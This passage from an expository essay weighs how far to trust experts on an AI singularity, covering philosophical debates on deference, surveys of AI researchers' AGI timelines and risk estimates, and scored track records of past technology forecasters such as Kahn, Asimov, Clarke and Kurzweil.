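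These explanations make the silence likely whether or not a singularity is coming. Suppose the chance of such silence in 2010 was 90% if no singularity was coming this century, and 80% if one was. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which lowers a 5% prior only to 4.5%. Newspapers and governments now discuss the subject constantly, but largely because AI has improved, so their attention adds little evidence for anyone who has already taken that improvement into account.

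How much weight to give the number of people who hold an opinion still depends on how independently they formed it. Goldman showed that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if she would be just as likely to follow the first when he is wrong as when he is right. David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that opinions that aren't independent can still add evidence, for instance because a follower may be good at choosing whom to follow. If careful people compare several thinkers and all repeat the same one, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable. Goldman could answer that such people aren't following blindly, in which case the weight of their agreement depends on how carefully they chose.

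Yudkowsky's favourite objection to following the majority is that most people believe in God, so a consistent majoritarian should too. Lewis accepts the challenge and puts the probability of God's existence at about 10%. He gives little weight to the number of believers, because they mostly didn't reach their belief independently, and more to the fact that intelligent and well-informed people tend to be atheists. This is reasonable, but it means he is deciding whose opinions count rather than simply following the majority.

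### Following a broad coalition

In *Common sense as a prior*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) proposed that people should believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He suggested identifying trustworthy people by signs that almost everyone accepts, such as academic or business success. As a rough guide, he offered the top tenth of people with an education equivalent to that of the Ivy League, a group of elite American universities.

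Beckstead wanted to stop people from trusting whoever impresses them personally, since they tend to be impressed by people who share their blind spots. A broad coalition has many different blind spots, which partly cancel out. He thought the coalition would take his own circle (LessWrong and the effective altruism movement) more seriously if it knew more about them, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of their more unusual views.

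His rule allows some dissent. Someone with new evidence can disagree with the coalition's present opinion if she thinks its members would agree with her once they saw that evidence, and she can test this by trying to persuade some of them. Winning an argument isn't enough. The world's cleverest creationist could easily beat an ordinary schoolboy in a debate about evolution, but the schoolboy should hardly change his mind, because he knows that other people could beat the creationist.

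The replies to Yoreth show what happens without such a rule. One reader listed Stephen Hawking, Martin Rees, Max Tegmark, Bostrom, Michio Kaku, Chalmers and Hanson, and thought that all of them, except perhaps Rees, would give AI more than a 10% chance of surpassing the human level within 50 to 100 years. The reader knew of no equally eminent doubters. Others soon named the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Hofstadter. At that time, Hofstadter expected human-level AI to take until the middle or later part of the millennium.

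Another reader answered that 10% was a low bar, since anyone who gave a lower figure would need to be very sure about ninety years of research. Someone else pointed out that none of the people listed were AI theorists, and that Yoreth had questioned an intelligence explosion, not the arrival of very smart machines. The lists also included only people who had spoken about the subject, so they are weak evidence of what eminent people in general thought.

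Wei Dai, another LessWrong member, raised a harder problem in the comments under Beckstead's essay. Several film studios chose Blu-ray discs over a rival format because of a copy-protection system called BD+, which an analyst expected to last ten years. Someone broke it about a month after the first discs using it went on sale. Wei Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless. The consultants who sold it had no reason to say so, and those who checked it may have been embarrassed to admit it was probably easy to break when they couldn't break it themselves. Executives who asked a broad group of clever people would have been told to hire consultants, which they had already done.

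Beckstead accepted that the coalition would have been wrong here. He thought the executives should have deferred to the cryptographers if they could find out what the cryptographers believed, and otherwise stayed very modest. Yudkowsky worried that people would decide afterwards who belonged to the elite, so that the rule could never be shown to fail. For cryptography he would have asked one well-known specialist, Bruce Schneier. Beckstead replied that people should choose their signs of trustworthiness in advance and stick to them.

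That answer deals with cherry-picking but not with missing information, which is the larger problem in judging claims about the singularity. Beckstead expects people to be accurate mainly where mistakes will soon hurt them, and less accurate where the risks and rewards are far off. In 2013 few successful people had anything to lose by being wrong about machine intelligence, so their opinion was weak evidence. Many now have jobs or investments that depend on being right about it, at least over the next few years, so their views on that period should be better than their views on 2060.

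### Following those who have studied the argument

It seems natural to give most weight to people who have examined the singularity claims in detail. Yudkowsky defended a strict version of this view in 2009, when he answered readers' questions in a LessWrong thread. Hanson pressed him to explain why distinguished AI researchers disagreed with his conclusions. Yudkowsky replied that, by default, he assumed experts on narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) had reached their views on the singularity by snap judgement, without breaking the problem into parts and analysing each one.

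This was an assumption about how busy academics behave, and Yudkowsky said he would drop it as soon as he saw an actual analysis. He applied it equally to the specialists who said that a singularity would come soon and go well. The test case was the AAAI panel's sceptical report, published that August. Hanson pointed out that the panel members had reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion, so had presumably considered the central idea. Yudkowsky replied that the report contained no arguments, and that academics had every reason to dismiss a subject that sounded silly.

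Hanson then directed the complaint back at Yudkowsky, who had not set out his main arguments in a compact paper and sent it to a standard journal, nor asked the panel members for their reasons. Hanson thought this looked like a contest over status, in which each side waited for the other to come to it. Yudkowsky said he would gladly explain himself if Horvitz asked, but that trying to get senior researchers' attention would take a huge effort and probably fail.

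Both had a point. A verdict without reasons is weak evidence when nobody can tell how much thought went into it. But Yudkowsky didn't know how the panel had reached its view either, and his assumption let him discount almost everyone who disagreed with him until they had done work he had not made easy. Hanson advised considering how the dispute would look to an intelligent outsider who couldn't follow the arguments. That outsider would probably have sided with a panel of eminent researchers over a writer with few academic publications.

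People who have studied an argument closely chose to study it, so self-selection skews their opinions too. Lewis notes that most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists, probably in part because believers are more likely to take up the subject.

Lewis suggests looking at what happens when the disagreeing groups meet. In the early 1940s, experts on conventional explosives would probably have denied that anyone could soon make a bomb thousands of times more powerful, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. An outsider could have asked whether explosives experts changed their minds after talking to physicists, or what third parties with access to both groups had decided. Two such third parties, the American and German governments, had acted as if the physicists might be right.

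For the singularity, the results of this test are mixed. Close study made Garfinkel less worried, and Karnofsky's outside reviewers neither endorsed his conclusions as a whole nor refuted them. Hinton and Hofstadter became more worried, but they were reacting to new AI systems more than to the old arguments. It would be good evidence if close study reliably led people either to believe in an intelligence explosion or to reject it, but so far it has done neither.

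### Judging the argument oneself

The remaining option is to study the arguments and make up one's own mind. Philosophers have argued over how much weight a person may give her own conclusion when equally capable people reject it. Kelly (2010) discusses two people watching the end of a very close horse race side by side. They have equally good eyesight, but one thinks horse A won and the other thinks horse B did. Each should suspend judgement until they have more evidence. The *equal-weight view* is that people should treat every disagreement like this and give the opinion of an *epistemic peer* (someone just as well informed and as good at reasoning) as much weight as their own.

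Lewis defends a strong form of this view. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, who identifies trees equally well, is 40% sure. An outsider who knew nothing about trees would settle on 60%, having no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same. Adam may feel that the shape of the leaves proves him right, but he has already used the leaves to reach 80%, and using them again to resist Beatrice would count them twice. Most people have many peers and superiors on any question, so Lewis thinks their own convictions should hardly affect what they finally believe.

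Frances and Matheson (2018), in *Disagreement*, describe three alternatives to splitting the difference with a peer who disagrees. On the steadfast view, a person may keep her opinion. On the justificationist view, whether she may keep it depends on how well justified she was before the disagreement. On the total evidence view, which Kelly defends, both the original evidence and the disagreement count. Kelly objects that splitting the difference treats the two conclusions as equally good even when one person has reasoned well from the evidence and the other badly.

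Brian Weatherson points out that the equal-weight view also applies to itself. Equally capable philosophers reject it, so someone who follows it should become less confident in it. Lewis admits that most of the philosophers and clever friends he might defer to don't share his view. He responds by being modest about everything except modesty itself, a solution he calls inelegant. He adds that many other theories have similar problems when applied to themselves.

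Deference also has a practical drawback, because if everyone deferred, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. A commenter on Lewis's essay describes a crowd taking turns to guess the weight of a cow, each person mixing their own observation with the average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the average approaches the truth. When everyone after the first person gives 90% of the weight to the earlier guesses, a hundred people cut the typical error of a single observation by only about a third, whereas a hundred independent people would cut it by nine-tenths. Lewis suggests that people keep two probabilities, one from their own assessment and one that takes everybody's opinion into account. They should usually publish the first, so that others can combine it with theirs, and act on the second.

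Yudkowsky thinks this kind of modesty goes much too far. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues that outsiders can sometimes predict when experts will fail. His main example is the Bank of Japan. Though not an economist, he thought its monetary policy was disastrously tight. In a stock market, an investor who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading on it, which corrects the price. But nobody could get rich by correcting the Bank, and its governors lost nothing personally by being wrong. The Bank later loosened its policy, and Yudkowsky thought the results supported its critics.

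Yudkowsky groups the causes of such failures under three headings, and all of them could affect academic opinion about the singularity. The first is decision-makers who don't benefit from deciding well. An AI professor, for example, gains almost nothing from an accurate forecast for 2060. The second is information that one side has but can't credibly pass on, as with BD+. The third is a situation that would improve if everyone changed together, but in which anyone who changes alone is worse off. A professor who took the singularity seriously in 2009 risked her reputation, although the subject would have been respectable if all her colleagues had joined her.

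Lewis replies that a good explanation of why experts might fail doesn't show that an amateur will do better. Drug companies want favourable results, but these are easier to get with a drug that works. Critics of a profession often share its biases and lack its knowledge. Lewis gives the example of students who think their first economics course has proved that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. When a poll asked 38 leading American economists whether a minimum wage would make jobs harder to find for low-skilled workers, they were fairly evenly divided. They all knew the argument from the first course, so they must also have known something that the students didn't. Lewis judges that even people with a reputation for being correctly contrarian are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not.

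*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper on Goldman's question, likewise calls it extremely unpromising for novices to settle such disputes by assessing the issue themselves, because they lack the experts' training.

Yudkowsky thinks a person should judge her own reliability using everything she knows about it, including her training and past results. He imagines the first AI that is more intelligent than any human. If it judged itself only by the average record of those who have believed this about themselves, it would conclude that it was a patient in a psychiatric hospital. He still defers to others when he has evidence that their judgement is better. He once spent about two months scripting a lesson on how to abandon failing projects, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to test an improvised one on volunteers. The scripted lesson failed,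 and he has since been slow to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons.

A layperson can trust her own judgement more on some parts of the singularity claim than on others. In 2010 Yoreth also argued that no mind can hold a complete model of itself, so an AI could not deliberately improve itself. Other readers answered that it could improve one part at a time, or build faster processors without understanding its whole design. People build aircraft carriers that no single person fully understands. Anyone can follow this exchange and see that Yoreth's argument doesn't rule out self-improvement, whatever the eminent people on either list believed. But reasoning alone can't show how quickly the returns to AI research diminish.

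Lewis allows for a compromise of this kind, in which a person works out for herself how the considerations fit together and defers to others on how much weight each one deserves. She could see for herself, for example, that an intelligence explosion requires machines capable of AI research, returns that don't diminish too quickly, and enough computing power for the experiments. She could then ask AI researchers how much of their work current systems can do, and economists what their data show about returns. A laboratory head may know more than either group about how much a shortage of computing power is slowing his researchers, but he may also be trying to raise money to buy more.

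## What surveys of experts have found

Researchers have surveyed experts since at least 2009, mostly about when human-level AI will arrive. Only a few surveys have covered whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and experts are much less sure about that.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute compares their answers with those of the general public and about 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments.

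In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI, would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

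The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes one half in about 2057.

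Asking people to predict each other's opinions can also lead to mistakes. In 2025 the panel estimated what share of its members would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

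The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined chance of 35%. That is hard to reconcile with their AGI forecast, which implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages can be higher than medians, which may explain part of the gap. Otherwise, either experts think AI could have as much impact as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, or they didn't check that their answers were consistent.

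The AAAI, whose 2009 panel had doubted an intelligence explosion, surveyed 475 AI researchers for a report in March 2025. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. This result doesn't show when they expect AGI, because a researcher who expects someone to find a better method next year could have answered the same way as one who expects to wait a century.

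Opinions about policy aren't forecasts either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher might favour this because she thinks disaster is likely, or because she thinks even a 5% chance of it is too high.

Who is surveyed can matter more than any of this. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as the median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, from an earlier round of the project's open online survey. The expert panel's date for a similar milestone was twenty years later. People who volunteer for a survey on an AI forecasting website are probably not typical of the field.

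The panel's answers may also be out of date. In November 2026, six months after the panel answered, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues cited in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. They all now think a company will probably be able to replace its human AI researchers with machines at some point in 2027. They are a handful of people, and one of them had already put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%, so their views can't substitute for the panel's.

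### How the dates have moved

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012–13 about when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median estimates were a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has since led larger surveys with a stricter definition. Participants estimate when unaided machines will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Everyone contacted had published at a leading AI conference or in a leading AI journal in the previous year. In 2022, 738 people took part (17% of those contacted), and in 2023, 2,778 did (15%).

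| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | the same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | the same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if by 2100 at all |

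Experts in 2016 were answering a harder question, so their later date doesn't show that they had become more pessimistic. Comparing 2016 with 2023 is safer because the wording stayed almost the same. The date moved by one year in the first six years and by thirteen in the next fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest.

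In July 2025, AlexChalk asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. None seem to have appeared since.

### Tasks and occupations

Grace's team assigned its questions to respondents at random. In its 2023 survey, 1,714 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task, and 774 estimated when they would be able to do every occupation. The team told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

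The forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Because occupations are made up of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

In the study's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several reasons for the difference. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them how much those jobs involve. They may also have pictured employers replacing people, despite the instructions.

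Whatever the reason for the gap, if both questions describe the same event, at least one of the two dates will be wrong by more than 34 years, whenever the event happens.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a year for each. The others received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. People who named years put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The much-quoted date of 2047 therefore combines one group's estimate of about 2040 with the other's of about 2057.

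Some answers about risk were inconsistent as well. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%. A disaster with a particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any AI-related cause, but specifying the cause made it seem more likely.

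### Asking about an intelligence explosion

Researchers in Grace's surveys also assessed a version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023, the median answer among 299 respondents was that the argument had an "about even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

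Other respondents estimated what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The medians were:

| Outcome | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Good's version of the singularity is closest to the bottom row. Combining that row with a 50% chance of all-task machines by 2047 gives about a 5% chance of vastly superior machines by 2049 and 30% by 2077. Starting from the date for all occupations instead moves the 30% date to 2146. These figures are rough because they multiply medians from different groups, but they show that the typical researcher thinks a slow transition is much more likely than a sudden one.

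Only one of the medians has changed since 2016, from 50% to 60%. Researchers brought their estimated date for human-level AI forward by thirteen years without changing their minds about what would follow. They may have learned something from new systems about the date but nothing about the aftermath. The stable medians could reflect settled conviction, but people who have rarely considered a question can also keep giving the same round numbers.

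Newer surveys have mostly approached the subject indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a round of panel questions from late 2025 about the mechanism behind an explosion of AI capabilities. The published highlights concern coding tests, hiring, company valuations and data centres, and changes in any of these would not settle whether AI improvement is self-reinforcing. METR (2025) asked more directly how much automated AI research would speed up progress, but its pilot had 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, too few to represent either group.

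### Four months of persuasion

Most surveys record opinions that nobody has challenged, but participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, had to defend theirs. According to Rose Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons.

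For AGI, participants estimated when Nick Bostrom would say that it existed. Only five AI specialists answered that question, so their figures are fragile.

| Median estimate | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 9% | 1% |
| AGI by 2050 | 46% | 20.5% |
| AGI by 2100 | 87% | 75% |
| Human extinction because of AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups gave fairly similar estimates of whether AGI would arrive this century, but the specialists' estimate of extinction was about eight times higher. Their main disagreement was therefore about what AGI would do. Discussion barely narrowed this disagreement, and few people changed their minds, even though participants were rewarded for persuading others.

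The difference over dates has since disappeared, and in the 2026 panel superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than experts did. The panel had different participants and asked a somewhat different question, but the new AI systems of those four years probably changed superforecasters' views more than four months of argument had. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated AI progress and were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-range questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did over the following period.

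Experts' estimates of danger also depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Two people who agree about how dangerous a given kind of AI would be can therefore give very different estimates of the risk if they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

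### How much the numbers can bear

About 85% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not take part, and their views may differ from those of the participants. Among those who did take part, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If only 25% of the others would have done so, the share among all the researchers contacted would be 27%. To limit this bias, the team paid participants and revealed little about the subject in advance. Most groups also responded at similar rates. A very large bias is therefore unlikely. But surveys of AI researchers can't correct for who enters the field, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may include too many people who are optimistic about its potential.

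Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. But it also means that more than nine in ten respondents gave something closer to a first impression, so their answers are poor evidence that claims about a singularity have survived careful scrutiny.

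The medians don't show how much researchers disagree. When 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, the median was 5%, but the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than the others. Many respondents seem unaware of how widely they differ. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

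A large sample gives a precise estimate of what researchers think on average, but not necessarily of when something will happen. If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the average of all 2,778 forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. Shared errors seem to be large, since the same community can give dates decades apart depending on how the question is worded.

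### Why a survey still beats a list of names

Yoreth's readers traded lists of eminent believers and doubters, but making either list longer would not have shown what most experts thought. A survey starts from a list that wasn't compiled to support either side, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, so it reaches many people who would never have written about the subject.

Surveys also make people put numbers on their opinions, which famous people rarely have to do. Because the wording is fixed, repeating a survey can show whether opinion has changed. Grace's team could discover how unstable the answers were only by asking similar questions in different ways, a check that nobody runs on a quotation from someone like Stephen Hawking.

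The 2023 statement on extinction showed that some distinguished researchers were worried, but a list of signatures couldn't show how common that worry was. In that autumn's survey, at least 38% of researchers gave a 10% or greater chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the worry was common. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

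## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Most of the forecasts that experts have given in surveys can't be checked for decades. Many older technology forecasts can be checked now, and several people who have done so reached very different verdicts. One futurist's predictions are 86% right by his own count and 7% right by a critic's, and much of the gap comes from how the two men scored them.

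### How to score an old forecast

Scoring a forecast requires first working out what it meant. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) quotes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was close but slightly high. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be available between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they would have to be. Another from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The network that became the internet has grown steadily since the late 1960s, so when this forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

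Even a precise forecast can be scored incorrectly. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy treated each of several hundred long-range forecasts as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study scored it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Forecasters are poor judges of their own predictions, and even neutral judges disagree about how to score near misses and predictions with several parts. Suppose a futurist makes many three-part predictions, and each part has an independent 70% chance of coming true. A judge who scores each part separately will rate the futurist about 70% accurate, but one who requires all three parts to be right will arrive at about 34%.

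A forecaster's hit rate means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect score is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Judges can rate each prediction's difficulty, but where the data exist, it is better to compare the forecaster with other people who answered the same questions, or with a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

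If the forecaster gave probabilities, the scorer can also take confidence into account. The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Finally, the scorer has to avoid picking out famous hits, by choosing a source in advance and scoring everything in it. The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so an admirer could quote the first prediction and a critic the second.

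### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. Kahn's biographer called it "the fundamental text" of futurology, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The book listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century, including pocket telephones and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

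In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight technologists and futurists judge the whole list, and they found that fewer than half the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Computer chips were already improving steadily in 1967, which probably made their future easier to predict than that of medicine or transport.

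Muehlhauser took "very likely" to mean a probability of 90–95% and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. The Brier score measures the error in probability forecasts, so lower is better. If Kahn and Wiener were 90% sure of each innovation and 45% arrived, their average score was 0.45. They would have scored 0.25 by giving each innovation a 50% chance.

Karnofsky draws a different lesson in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He thinks forecasters can be overconfident and still have something useful to say, and that people who make interesting predictions often get 40–50% of them right. His view is fair to Kahn and Wiener, but a reader in 1967 had only their stated confidence to go on and would have expected about twice as many of the innovations as actually arrived.

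### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when they haven't been chosen for being right. He picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and he hired the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions. Arb excluded their fiction and searched 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction. Its contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Arb also offered readers $5 for each entry they persuaded it to correct.

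These results cover predictions at least 30 years ahead. The hit rates exclude ambiguous cases, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

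In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by about 1983.

Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and called the overall record "fine". He says he had no numerical standard and relied on how hard the predictions seemed. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 of the predictions that Arb could mark right or wrong were difficult, purely technical and clearly dated. The writers got 11 of these right, which is a good result from a very small sample.

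### A harsher review

In the same year, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He read each prediction as written, counted near misses as misses and refused to score statements that something "may" happen. Only three had made enough precise predictions for a meaningful accuracy rate. The business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Predictions by others, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score.

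Luu thinks these futurists failed because they knew too little about the subjects they covered and applied one or two big ideas to everything. Toffler often based forecasts on trends that were about to stop. Dixon foresaw in 1998 that telephone lines would get cheaper, but concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected people to take up mobile phones quickly, but didn't see that these would make the extra lines pointless.

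For contrast, Luu also looked at predictors with deep knowledge of their field. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right, and Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s described the rise of the web very accurately. But Luu chose these people from memory because they had done well, and he acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Yegge's predictions also mostly covered only the next five to ten years. Knowing the subject probably helps, but these examples can't show how much.

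### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil claims 86% accuracy for 147 predictions, counting 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out. His business partner Peter Diamandis has repeated the figure. The two men founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, so both had a financial interest in Kurzweil's reputation.

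Other people have scored the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues made the book one of their five case studies, and Armstrong twice recruited volunteers to rate its predictions on a five-point scale from true to false.

| Scorer | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false |
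| Volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | 12% of ratings "true" and 52% "false" |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | 7% correct |

In the first volunteer assessment, Armstrong rated all 172 predictions and one other person rated 68% of them, but nobody else rated even half. The second had 34 assessors, who each rated 91 of the 105 predictions on average. The predictions for 2019 did much worse than those for 2009, with false or weakly false ratings outnumbering true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. One would expect this if Kurzweil had the direction of change right but the speed wrong, because an error in the speed grows with time.

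Judges can also disagree about whether a vague prediction came true. A comment under *Assessing Kurzweil*, which gives the results for 2009, notes that charitable judges will find such a prediction basically true, while others won't. In partial defence of Kurzweil, the comment adds that if he expressed himself badly, judges sometimes scored a prediction he never meant to make, and most accidental predictions are false.

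### Why the reviewers disagree

Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up, for example by grouping "weakly true" with "true". Luu thinks anything short of true is false. Arb marked as correct a prediction that said only that people "may well" use computers to make the most of human creativity, which Luu would not have scored at all. Arb's figures also leave out near misses. If all the near misses and ambiguous cases in its table are counted as misses, Asimov's accuracy drops to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Luu accepts that the three writers would still be well ahead of the futurists he assessed.

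Luu also objects to the 12% of "true" ratings for 2019, because that figure adds up individual votes from people who skipped different questions. He prefers to average the votes on each prediction, which leaves only 3 of the 105 rounding to "true". But averaging makes every extreme verdict rarer, since a single dissenter can pull a prediction towards the middle of the scale. It also lowers the share of flatly false predictions from 52% to 30%, though Kurzweil's record is poor by either method.

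The scorers also worked from different lists of predictions (147 for Kurzweil, 105 for Armstrong and 59 for Luu), and famous futurists may have become famous by making bold predictions. Someone who plans to rely on a prediction as written should use a strict score like Luu's. Partial credit makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a futurist saw roughly what was coming.

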